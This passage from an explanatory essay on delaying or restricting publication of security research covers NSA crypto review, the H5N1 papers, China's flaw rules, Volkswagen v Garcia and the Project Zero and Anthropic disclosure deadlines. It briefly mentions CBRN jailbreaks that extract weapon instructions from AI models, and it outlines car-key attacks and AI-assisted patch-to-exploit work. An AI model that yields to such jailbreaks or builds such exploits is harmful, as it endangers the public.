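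Davida alone dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge directly applicable to working systems, so the review would have no natural boundary. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. His fear was understandable after his experience in 1978, but the government never made the review compulsory. It used export controls to restrict cryptographic software until around the end of the 1990s.

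By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the review. The NSA raised concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those were resolved. This is fairly good evidence that the review did little harm. It is weaker evidence that the review protected anything, because an author with a damaging paper could ignore the NSA or never submit it. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through while reviewers at a journal were already reading it.

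The arrangement also suited an unusually small field. A few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency had the expertise to read them. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences met those conditions.

The NSF tried a firmer rule for research it funded. In December 1980 it gave a grant to Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, on condition that he submit any results that might need classification for its review before publishing them. If the review took more than 60 days, he could publish without anyone's permission. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology nevertheless objected to the clause when Ronald Rivest, another of RSA's inventors, was due to receive a similar grant, and it negotiated different wording. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA for comment at the same time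 as it sent them to other experts.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed nearly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two groups found ways to make it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use to predict what will happen in humans. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam introduced mutations into H5N1 and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it became airborne. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison put a mutated H5 surface protein on a virus whose other genes came from the 2009 pandemic strain. Both groups had funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

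The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings without the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The recommendation was a scope limit with no end date. It was not binding, because the research was unclassified and the government had no ready legal means of stopping the journals.

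Both sides thought that some scientists should have the details. Laboratories monitoring bird flu in places such as Egypt, Indonesia and Vietnam could use the list of mutations to check whether natural viruses were acquiring them, and vaccine researchers had an interest in it too. The board therefore wanted the government to arrange for people with a legitimate need to receive the full papers, and the editors of both journals said they would cooperate only if it did.

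The government could not set up a system in time for sharing the withheld methods with selected laboratories. Somebody would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified, and then trust all of them not to pass the details on. Research also loses its usual exemption from US export controls when its results will not be published openly, so sending the methods to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, flu researchers and public health officials concluded that selective sharing was not practical in the near term, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay.

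The biosecurity board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. By then Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It now thought that the papers would not immediately enable anybody to cause harm, and that the results could help with surveillance. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he obtained under protest in April. *Science* published his paper in June.

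Supporters of the original advice made a serious argument that a method for making a virus more transmissible cannot be withdrawn once published, and that even a very small chance of a pandemic could outweigh the scientific benefits, especially if surveillance teams were too thinly spread to use the information. The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper were presumably not persuaded that the revisions had changed this balance.

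The best arguments against withholding the bird flu research were practical. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta, and other people had read the manuscripts. Passing a virus repeatedly through animals is an old technique, so an expert could guess much of the method from a summary. Some of the mutations already existed in natural viruses. Countries that supplied samples for flu research might also stop sending them if Americans decided who could see the results.

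No attack or accident is publicly known to have come from the two papers. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't settle the argument, because the feared catastrophe would be rare. Withholding the flu methods permanently was harder to defend than withholding the weapon instructions that a CBRN jailbreak may extract from an AI model, because surveillance teams needed to look for the same mutations that a malicious laboratory might copy.

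### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

On 20 January 2012, while the board was reconsidering its advice, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible so that governments and the public could discuss the risks. The pause restricted new research and did not directly affect publication of the two finished papers.

After 60 days, the scientists still had not agreed on rules for resuming the research. They had set an end date for the pause but had not said who would decide whether the discussion had gone far enough, or what would happen if it had not. They extended the pause without setting a new date. It ended on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it began, when 40 scientists declared that its aims had been met in some countries. Researchers in the United States or with American funding were to wait until the US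 government finished its own rules.

The flu researchers wanted to get back to work, but ending the pause on time would have looked reckless while governments were still deliberating, and no government had promised to finish by a particular day. Time limits fail for a different reason under the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets an agency keep renewing an order that suits it. In October 2014, the US government announced its own pause on funding for experiments that might make flu and two other viruses more dangerous. It was to last until a new policy was ready, which took until December 2017.

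Rules for such research probably deserved more than 60 days of thought, and one could defend both delays on those grounds. But that is a reason to choose a longer period at the start, or to name somebody who must publicly justify each extension.

### China's rules on software flaws

China has gone further than the United States by regulating by law when ordinary software flaws can be published. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Public Security issued the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which took effect on 1 September 2021.

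Under the rules, a researcher may not publish a flaw before the vendor has provided a fix. If she thinks it is necessary to publish earlier, she must assess this with the vendor and report to the two ministries, which make their own assessment. She may not release tools designed to exploit the flaw, even after the fix. She also may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's vendor. During major national events, she needs the Ministry of Public Security's consent to publish at all.

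Vendors must report a flaw to MIIT within two days of learning of it. The rules encourage but do not require researchers to report to the ministry too. Vendors must also repair flaws promptly, but if they don't, the rules set no general date after which a researcher may publish. An uncooperative vendor can therefore delay publication, much as vendors did before disclosure deadlines became common, leaving users unaware of a flaw the state knows about.

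The two-day rule worries foreign security specialists because very few vendors can write and test a fix that quickly, so MIIT will often hold details of a flaw that attackers could still use. In *Sleight of Hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how MIIT shares flaw reports with other Chinese bodies, some of which have ties to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. They showed that spies could obtain the reports through these channels, but not that spies had used a particular flaw obtained this way.

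Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that China-based attackers had used previously unknown flaws more over the preceding year, and judged that this probably reflected the new rules. The timing fits, but Chinese groups were already skilled at finding such flaws and attacks can increase for many other reasons, so the evidence for a causal link is suggestive at best.

The evidence is clearer that companies face pressure to tell the state early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used by software worldwide, and followed coordinated disclosure practice by reporting it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. In December MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from a cybersecurity information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. Alibaba was not the tool's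 vendor, so the two-day duty did not obviously apply to it.

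## Volkswagen v Garcia: a court stops a paper for two years

In 2013 Volkswagen stopped a paper by three researchers by persuading an English court that the paper probably contained a stolen trade secret. The researchers had signed no agreement with Volkswagen, whereas Boots had a contract with the scientists it silenced, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies only to people who seek a patent.

### Three ways to copy a car key

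An immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key exchanges the correct coded messages with a unit in the car. In 2012 Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege, then all at Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands, studied an immobiliser chip called Megamos Crypto, which 26 makes of vehicle used in at least some models. The local police had told them that thieves were taking some cars by methods nobody could explain.

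The manufacturer kept secret the chip's cipher, the procedure that scrambles the messages. The researchers extracted it from the software for the Tango Programmer, a device costing about €1,000 that can add new keys to a car. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) describes three attacks that recover the 96-bit secret number stored in a key. A thief would need to get a radio device close to both the car and its key, which a parking attendant could easily do.

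| Target of the attack | Weakness | Effort | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cipher | Its internal state is only 56 bits long | Under two days on a specialised machine, by the researchers' estimate | A new cipher |
| Key updates | Many chips let anyone overwrite the secret number in 16-bit pieces | 30 minutes | Locking the chip's memory, which owners can do with a radio reader |
| Weak keys | Some carmakers set the first 32 bits to zero | A few minutes on a laptop, after building a 1.5-terabyte table | Random secret numbers |

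The researchers tried the second attack on several cars and started the engines.

### From notice to publication

In November 2012 the researchers notified EM Microelectronic, the Swiss company that made the chip. They planned to publish nine months later, in August 2013. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says that the customary notice is six weeks for software and six months for hardware, and that EM reacted slowly.

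The French company Thales designed the algorithm in the mid-1990s and licensed it to EM. EM sold chips to Delphi, which sold complete immobilisers to carmakers, including Volkswagen. Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. By then Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham, so Volkswagen could sue in England.

Volkswagen and Thales asked the High Court in London to stop the paper. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, an order that applies until a full trial ([2013] EWHC 1832 (Ch)). It had no fixed end date. In a notice, Verdult and colleagues said the order barred them from publishing the technical contents "until further notice". They also printed a cryptographic hash of the paper, a string of characters that revealed none of its contents but would later let them prove what they had written.

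The researchers withdrew the paper from the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference. Verdult still spoke there that August, but he could not discuss the flaw in the cipher. The University of Birmingham said it was disappointed by the judgment and would "defer publication", according to Security Magazine.

The dispute ended in a negotiated agreement. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015) reports that Volkswagen accepted publication once the researchers had removed one sentence about a component of the chip's calculations. The gap is in Definition 3.8 of the published paper, which should specify the cipher's output function but instead says that the authors have "deliberately omitted" it. The researchers presented the paper at USENIX on 12 August 2015, almost exactly two years late.

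### Why the judge stopped the paper

An English court will normally grant an interim injunction if the claimant has a serious case and waiting for trial would do more harm than a temporary ban. If the order would restrict free expression, the claimant must meet a stricter test and be "likely to establish that publication should not be allowed", under section 12(3) of the Human Rights Act, quoted in Litigation Letter's *Freedom of expression by protesters*. UK Human Rights Blog's *Semi-naked RocknRoll pics can’t be published in Sun, rules High Court* (2013), discussing a privacy case, explains that courts usually take "likely" to mean more likely than not. Birss therefore had to predict who would win at trial, a month after Volkswagen had first heard of the paper.

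Volkswagen sued for breach of confidence. English law generally lets people take apart a product they have bought and use what they learn, but a court can stop someone from using a secret if they know, or ought to know, that it came from a leak or a theft. The case therefore depended on how the makers of the Tango Programmer had got the algorithm. They could have worked it out lawfully from the chip, a process the court heard would cost about €50,000, or someone could have leaked it to them. Birss thought misuse of a secret was more likely, and that the researchers should have realised the software had a doubtful origin.

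He then weighed the public interest. He recognised the value of academic free speech but said "there is another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He was concerned "that car crime would be facilitated" (quoted in Bitdefender, 2015).

The researchers' refusal to publish a redacted paper also counted against them. Engadget's *UK court sides with Volkswagen on security concerns over key pairing* places the offer of a redacted version after the ruling, but the two sides had already argued in court over whether the paper should appear unedited. Garcia argued that the public had a right to see the weaknesses in systems it relied on. Birss accepted that the researchers were not to blame for Volkswagen's late discovery of the problem. He still thought they should have agreed to wait longer, and he dismissed their talk of responsible disclosure as a "mantra" and "a self-justification".

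Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer, both connected with Royal Holloway, University of London, criticised the judgment. They pointed out that responsible disclosure, as researchers use the term, includes a publication date set at the start. Birss's definition left out the date, which made the researchers look stubborn for keeping to theirs. They also doubted that Birss had enough evidence to conclude that somebody had misused a secret.

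They were right about the date. But a deadline given to a chip maker helps car owners only if the chip maker warns the carmakers, and EM apparently didn't warn Volkswagen. A solicitor's commentary, *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), also noted that the researchers did not speak to Volkswagen until much nearer the conference. Because 26 makes were affected, the researchers could reasonably have expected EM to pass the warning on, but they could easily have written to the largest carmakers themselves.

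### An old chip in cars that nobody could update

The chip was already old when Volkswagen went to court. The datasheet for its first version dates from October 1997. Anyone with €1,000 and enough skill could have extracted the algorithm from the Tango software, as the researchers did.

The paper could still have told thieves something new. According to Verdult and colleagues, the software had elaborate protection against this kind of analysis, and none of the commercial tools could recover a key's secret number. Car thieves with the Tango Programmer had the algorithm but not the attacks, and they needed physical access to the car's internal network to use the device. Birss had reason to think a full description would help them.

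The purpose of the delay is less clear. Only a new design could fix the flaw in the cipher, so a car with the old chip was as vulnerable in 2015 as in 2013. To protect those cars, a ban would have had to last until they were scrapped. Carmakers could have used the two years to put better chips in new models, at an extra cost the researchers estimated at no more than a dollar each. In 2015 the researchers understood that somebody had taken measures against the attacks on key updates and weak keys. But EM had known about both since November 2012, so the injunction probably did little to prompt those measures. The Conversation's *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities*, an opinion piece, went further, saying the problem had gone unfixed.

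One of the practical attacks also required no knowledge of the algorithm. In the slower version of the key-update attack, a thief records one exchange between car and key, then tries every possible value for each 16-bit piece until the chip accepts the recorded message. This takes about two and a half hours. Owners could have prevented the attack by locking the chip, but they could not get the paper that explained how.

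There seems to be no public evidence on whether the injunction prevented any thefts. Volkswagen and the Dutch car trade association acknowledged the security problem in August 2015, according to NL Times' *Dutch researchers* (2015).

### Prior restraint in America and England

Lawyers call an order that forbids publication in advance a prior restraint. Unlike a penalty or an award of damages after publication, it prevents the public from reading the work and judging it.

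American courts are very reluctant to block speech before publication, which lawyers call prior restraint. The First Amendment protects speech in almost absolute terms, and the Supreme Court presumes that a prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the government meets a heavy burden of justification. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. American courts do grant injunctions to protect trade secrets, particularly against people who promised to keep them. Volkswagen would probably have found it much harder to get an injunction there against three academics who had made no such promise.

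English courts start from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression but allows restrictions necessary to protect other interests, including confidential information. They also dislike prior restraint in libel cases. Swan Turton's *Principle of no prior restraint in libel upheld by Court of Appeal* reports the court's reasoning that nobody can prove before trial that a publication has violated their right to a reputation. The court thought injunctions more appropriate in confidence cases. A libelled person can still win damages and public vindication after publication, but no judgment can make a published secret confidential again.

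That is a good reason to preserve a secret for a few weeks until trial, but a weaker one when the trial is years away, because the interim order then has much of the effect of a final one but is based on a fraction of the evidence.

### Two rulings from 2008

Radboud University had won a similar case five years earlier. In March 2008 its researchers reported serious flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in Dutch public transport cards and London's Oyster cards. The manufacturer, NXP, sued to stop their paper. The Dutch court ruled that freedom of expression covered publication and that a democratic society has a strong interest in seeing the results of scientific research. It also found that the researchers had disclosed the flaws to NXP carefully. The paper, which Garcia and Verdult co-wrote, appeared later that year.

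According to Communications of the ACM, Volkswagen probably would not have won in the Netherlands. That may be right, since both countries apply Article 10, but the cases had an important factual difference. The Radboud group had worked out the Mifare cipher by studying the product, so NXP could not argue that the researchers had relied on another company's probable theft. The Dutch court also attributed any damage to the sale of a flawed chip, whereas Birss focused on what criminals might do with the paper.

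The other case began in Boston that August. Zack Anderson and two other MIT students planned to describe weaknesses in the city's transit fare cards at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) sued, and on 9 August, the day before the talk, a federal judge issued a temporary order forbidding the students to give out information that would help people travel free. The conference had already given attendees the slides. The MBTA then made the students' confidential report public by filing it with the court.

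On 19 August a second judge let the order lapse. He thought the federal computer crime law the MBTA had relied on probably did not cover a talk to an audience, so he did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protected the students. The case is therefore less informative about prior restraint than its outcome might suggest. The students missed their talk, but the information the MBTA wanted to protect reached more people than the talk would have.

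The MBTA had asked for a five-month ban, the time it said it needed for repairs. The request came too late to do much good because the slides were already out, but it tied the length of the ban to a repair, which Volkswagen's injunction did not.

### What a narrower order could have done

Carolina and Paterson predicted that the Volkswagen ruling would discourage security research in Britain. Nobody has measured its effect separately, but there is now better evidence about legal threats in general. disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection for researchers, summarises a study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas in *Above the Parapets* (2026). Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents. Some had abandoned projects, cancelled talks or kept flaws to themselves, and three said people had offered them "life-changing money"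 for undisclosed flaws and for their silence. They chose researchers who had already faced legal risk, so the interviews show that the harm happens but not how common it is.

The 2015 agreement suggests a better order the court might have made. It left out one function, which takes 20 bits from inside the cipher and outputs one bit. The published paper gives the rest of the cipher in full, so other cryptographers can see why its internal state is too small and how to run it backwards. They cannot carry out the attack without finding the missing function elsewhere. A determined thief could still extract it from the Tango software, so the omission only makes the attack harder to copy. But for a flaw that nobody can repair in existing cars, permanently leaving out one function makes more sense than delaying the whole paper.

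Birss could have banned publication of that function alone and expressly allowed the researchers to publish the two attacks that did not depend on a flaw in the cipher, along with instructions for locking the chip. If Volkswagen needed time to change new models, he could have set an end date for the ban and required the company to show evidence of progress in court before he extended it. He had only weeks to decide, and neither side seems to have offered him this compromise. Volkswagen wanted the algorithm left out, and the researchers wanted to publish everything. An independent cryptographer could have advised him on which parts an attacker would need.

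## Fixed deadlines for software flaws: Google Project Zero and Anthropic

Volkswagen and the researchers it sued never agreed on a publication date. Google's Project Zero team avoids that dispute by stating the date in its first message to the vendor, and it almost always publishes on time, even if the vendor has not fixed the flaw. It has changed the rule several times and released unusually good data on how vendors responded. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, set a similar deadline for the flaws its models find but has kept to it less strictly.

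### From 90 days to 90 + 30

Project Zero started in 2014 and gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Until 2020 it could publish sooner if the vendor released a fix within the 90 days. Google (2015) described 90 days as a middle course, since CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, allowed 120.

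The fixed deadline sometimes expired shortly before a fix was due. In one case, the vendor's monthly patches were due two days later. In February 2015 Google therefore added a 14-day grace period for vendors that could name, before the deadline, a day in the following two weeks when they would release the fix. If a vendor needed longer, Project Zero still published on day 90. This is a sensible way to grant extensions, because the vendor has to commit to a date and can't keep asking for more time. Vendors also can't prolong the secrecy by refusing to fix a flaw, because Project Zero then publishes the report with an assessment of the vendor's response.

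In January 2020 Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days before publishing a flaw, even if the vendor fixed it on day 20. Willis (2020), who announced the change, complained that vendors were often "papering over the cracks", so attackers could get around a fix by slightly changing their code. Waiting the full 90 days would give vendors time to look for related flaws, and give users time to install a patch that was ready early. The change also stopped individual researchers from deciding case by case when to publish, which some vendors had found unpredictable.

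A year later, Willis (2021) reported that the incentive to finish early had produced no significant shift in how quickly vendors wrote patches, and that vendors still worried about details coming out before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore split the period in two, giving vendors up to 90 days to write a fix and users 30 more to install it. Willis admitted that the longer delay before publication would make it harder for defenders to test patches, detect attacks and decide which updates were urgent. In return, he expected to shorten both periods, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022, since multiples of seven would keep most deadlines off weekends. The periods were still 90 and 30 days in July 2025.

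Flaws that attackers are already using have had a much shorter deadline of seven days, with up to three days' grace from 2021.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis explained that much of the team's recent work concerned components such as chip drivers, whose makers pass their fixes to phone makers and other companies. Those companies can take a long time to add an existing fix, and an early notice lets them watch for one. Willis did not expect the notices to benefit attackers, because they contain nothing that would materially help them find the flaw. He accepted that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no such customers to warn. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure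 Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about the idea.

### What vendors did under the deadline

Google Project Zero counts 1,927 flaws subject to the 90-day deadline between 13 February 2015, when the grace period became available, and 29 July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60, about one in 32, before users had a fix.

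Subtracting the later figures from the team's totals for its whole history shows that it published 35 of 204 flaws, or about one in six, without a fix before the grace period. Most of the large improvement since then comes from the grace period itself. Before February 2015, vendors fixed about 83% of flaws within 90 days, compared with about 85% afterwards. The true improvement may be larger than two percentage points, because some vendors that used the extra fortnight could presumably have finished by day 90 if they had had to.

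Google's first published figures were too flattering. It reported in 2015 that vendors had fixed 95% of 73 flaws within 90 days, counting only flaws filed and fixed since the previous October. This left out every flaw that vendors were still working on, which is where the slow fixes would be.

Project Zero extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and each extension ended. The longest, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, brought the total time before disclosure to 216 days. Four of the other extensions are harder to understand because they covered flaws that attackers were already using. Such flaws had a seven-day deadline, but Project Zero allowed 23 days for one and about 100 days for each of the other three.

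None of these figures measures how fast the same vendors would have fixed the same flaws without a deadline. Project Zero points to the slow repairs in the years when vendors set the timing. It also says that one vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years and another doubled how often it released security updates. But many vendors were hiring security staff and introducing automatic updates during those years anyway. The team also understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the speed may therefore come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported, and Project Zero's data would not record those delays.

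### What economists found

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closest to supplying the missing comparison. They used data from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched public and secret flaws. Publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of finishing a patch each day while a flaw was secret, it would take 69 days to reach an even chance of a patch. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about 27 days.

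This is good evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but less direct evidence that deadlines work, because a deadline is supposed to make vendors act under the threat of publication. Flaws also don't become public at random. If people were more likely to publish flaws that attackers had started using, vendors might have fixed those quickly anyway.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) mathematically models how long a vendor chooses to take to patch a flaw. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of the losses that attacks cause its users, so it typically takes longer than would be best for everyone. Whoever controls the publication date can correct this by giving the vendor less time than it would choose. In the model, more time doesn't always lead to a better patch, which weakens a common argument for waiting. The model supports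 having a deadline but doesn't establish whether it should be 90 days or 30.

Publishing a fix can also increase attacks. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on decoy computers. They found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks on it, but patching a secret flaw caused a spike, presumably because attackers learned from the patch where to look, even without AI models to help them.

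### The policy of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero abolished the extra 30 days and the grace period. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, Project Zero will publish details a set number of days after the report, whatever the vendor has done. The deadline is 90 days for now, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

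The table shows when, under each version of the rule, Project Zero publishes the technical details of a flaw that attackers are not yet using. It assumes that a vendor needing a grace period asked for one in time.

| Rule | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 83 | Fix on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 100 |
| 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 113 | Day 120 |
| From 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90, before the fix |
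| 60-day deadline | Day 60 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 60, before the fix |
| 30-day deadline | Day 30 | Day 30, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

For now, the new rule lengthens the wait for any flaw that a vendor fixes in its first 60 days. It closely resembles the rule that Project Zero tried in 2020 and dropped because vendors didn't patch any sooner. This time, though, vendors know the period will shrink.

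Project Zero attributes the change to large language models, which help attackers find flaws and turn patches into working attacks. The models also make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw during an embargo. Project Zero now assumes that turning a patch into an attack takes no time, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect" model, and it thinks another month of silence after a patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. With the models' help, it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one counts as fixed.

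Three exceptions remain:

- Flaws that attackers are using fall under Google's separate policy for such cases.
- Project Zero may publish its own details once somebody else has published the flaw.
- A vendor can ask Project Zero to publish a flaw in its product.

All three allow earlier publication. A vendor that wants more time is unlikely to get it unless the flaw is in hardware, for which Project Zero says it will still occasionally allow longer.

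Project Zero's case for the shorter deadline is in tension with its older case for publishing unfixed flaws. It used to argue that publishing them barely helped attackers in the short term, because its reports usually described only one part of a full attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. If AI models can now turn a patch into an attack almost immediately, they can probably do much the same with a detailed report of an unpatched flaw. The vendors it consulted raised this danger, and Project Zero is cutting the period in stages because it accepted that a delay still has some short-term value.

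Vendors will have to work considerably faster by 2028. In early November 2026, Project Zero's tracker listed 57 reports from that year that vendors had fixed or otherwise closed. Vendors closed 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60 days. The deadline was 90 days, and some vendors could no doubt have worked faster. But another six flaws had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of those were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones, even though Project Zero is part of Google. Two of the Pixel flaws had been open for 231 days.

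### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

The case for a 30-day limit depends heavily on how quickly other people rediscover a flaw. Suppose they do so at a constant average rate. The probability that at least one person finds it within a given time is then

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time),

where exp(−rate × time) is the chance that nobody has found it yet.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else finds a flaw that has already been discovered. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the RAND research institute, examined more than 200 programs that exploit flaws that were secret when a private group acquired them, and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicates among more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated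 that someone else finds 15% to 20% of them within a year.

A yearly probability of 5.7% corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − 0.057), or about 0.059 a year. Over 90 days, the probability is 1 − exp(−0.059 × 90/365), or about 1.4%. The table applies the same method to the other estimates.

| Estimate | Found again within 90 days | Found again within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 5.7% a year | 1.4% | 0.5% |
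| Herr, Schneier and Morris, 15% a year | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, 20% a year | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, Android only, 20% in 90 days | 20% | 7.2% |

Herr, Schneier and Morris found that 20% of Android flaws were rediscovered within 90 days but only slightly more than 21% within 120, whereas a constant rate would give about 26%. People seem to rediscover flaws soon after the first discovery or hardly at all, perhaps because a new tool or technique leads several people to the same flaw at once. If rediscoveries do cluster early, spreading a yearly rate evenly understates the risk in the first three months.

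The studies also measured different things. The flaws in RAND's study came from people who wanted to keep using them and had good reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr, Schneier and Morris used public bug records, which mostly show what cooperative researchers reported. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet.

A case from 2026 gives a very different rate. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, found that a shopping website would accept a forged payment confirmation, letting anyone take a $5,000 item for free. When he reported the flaw in late April, the company told him he was the eleventh person to do so since March. The ten reports after the first came in about six weeks, or one every 4.2 days. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw is more than 99.9% within 30 days and nearly 100% within 90 days.

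This one case does not establish a typical rate. Anand wrote about it because it was extreme, and few people write about flaws that nobody else reported. By his account, the flaw was also easy to exploit, and strangers can test a shopping website much more easily than the inside of a phone's chip. Still, the case shows that rates far above the 2017 estimates are now possible.

The benefit of a shorter deadline depends on where ordinary flaws fall between these extremes. At RAND's rate, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 would prevent the rediscovery of only about one flaw in a hundred, which hardly justifies rushing every patch. At Anand's rate, both periods are far too long. The cut helps most when someone new finds the flaw about every 55 days, lowering the chance of rediscovery during the embargo from 81% to 42%. Even then, users benefit only if the vendor finishes its fix in the shorter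 time.

There seems to be no recent estimate of the rediscovery rate as careful as those from 2017. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug bounty now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Faster rediscovery could explain the increase, but so could many more people reporting the same flaws. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery too. Project Zero and Anthropic are probably right that the rate has risen, but the public evidence doesn't establish how far it has risen, which matters a great deal for choosing between 30 and 60 days.

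### Thirty minutes from patch to attack

Anand also tested how quickly someone could exploit a flaw after its fix was published. When the developers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, published fixes for several flaws, he read the announcement and used an AI model to work out what had changed. Within 30 minutes he had code that could crash a test application on his own computer. He thought that, with more work, the same flaw might allow a worse attack.

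The test was informal and used a simple flaw, and crashing a program is usually much easier than taking it over. The fix was also in public source code, which is easier to study than the compiled programs that companies like Microsoft distribute. Still, if an attacker needs hours instead of weeks, keeping quiet for a month after the patch protects very few people.

Users may also be exposed before they can install a fix. Anthropic studied fixes to Firefox, which is close to the best case for defenders because it updates automatically, and found a median gap of 19 days between a fix and the release containing it. An attacker who watches the source code can use that time to exploit the flaw, even if the finder has published nothing. Project Zero was therefore right to doubt the value of its extra 30 days, and faster releases would probably do more for users than any change to the publication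 date.

Other parts of Google still use a similar delay, though. From December 2026, Google's bug bounty program will wait 30 days after a fix, then automatically publish any report that earned at least $10,000.

### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and in closed software when it has authorisation. Its original disclosure deadline was 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027, with 30 days if the severity is critical or high and 45 days otherwise.

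Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45 under its earlier policy. If a vendor patched a serious flaw in 2028, 21 days after the report, Project Zero would publish the details on day 30 and Anthropic on about day 51. If the vendor had no patch by day 30, both would normally publish then.

Anthropic's deadlines are much more flexible than Project Zero's. Anthropic may give 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. For flaws that attackers are using, the target is seven days, which Anthropic can extend by another seven. It can publish early if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks, and it can wait longer if a patch is hard to install or a repair is exceptionally complex. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but the deadline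 keeps running.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that is particularly good at finding software flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that these organisations at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure standards.

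### Proving a finding without revealing it

Anthropic publishes a ledger in which each flaw first appears as a hash, the kind of string that the Volkswagen researchers printed in place of their paper. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how it works:

1. Anthropic writes a structured document about the flaw, including its location, a technical description and the steps for reproducing it.
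2. It runs the document through SHA-3-512, a standard mathematical function that produces a string of fixed length. Changing even one character of the document gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document.
3. It puts the string in the ledger. After it has told the maintainer, it adds the status and severity of the flaw.
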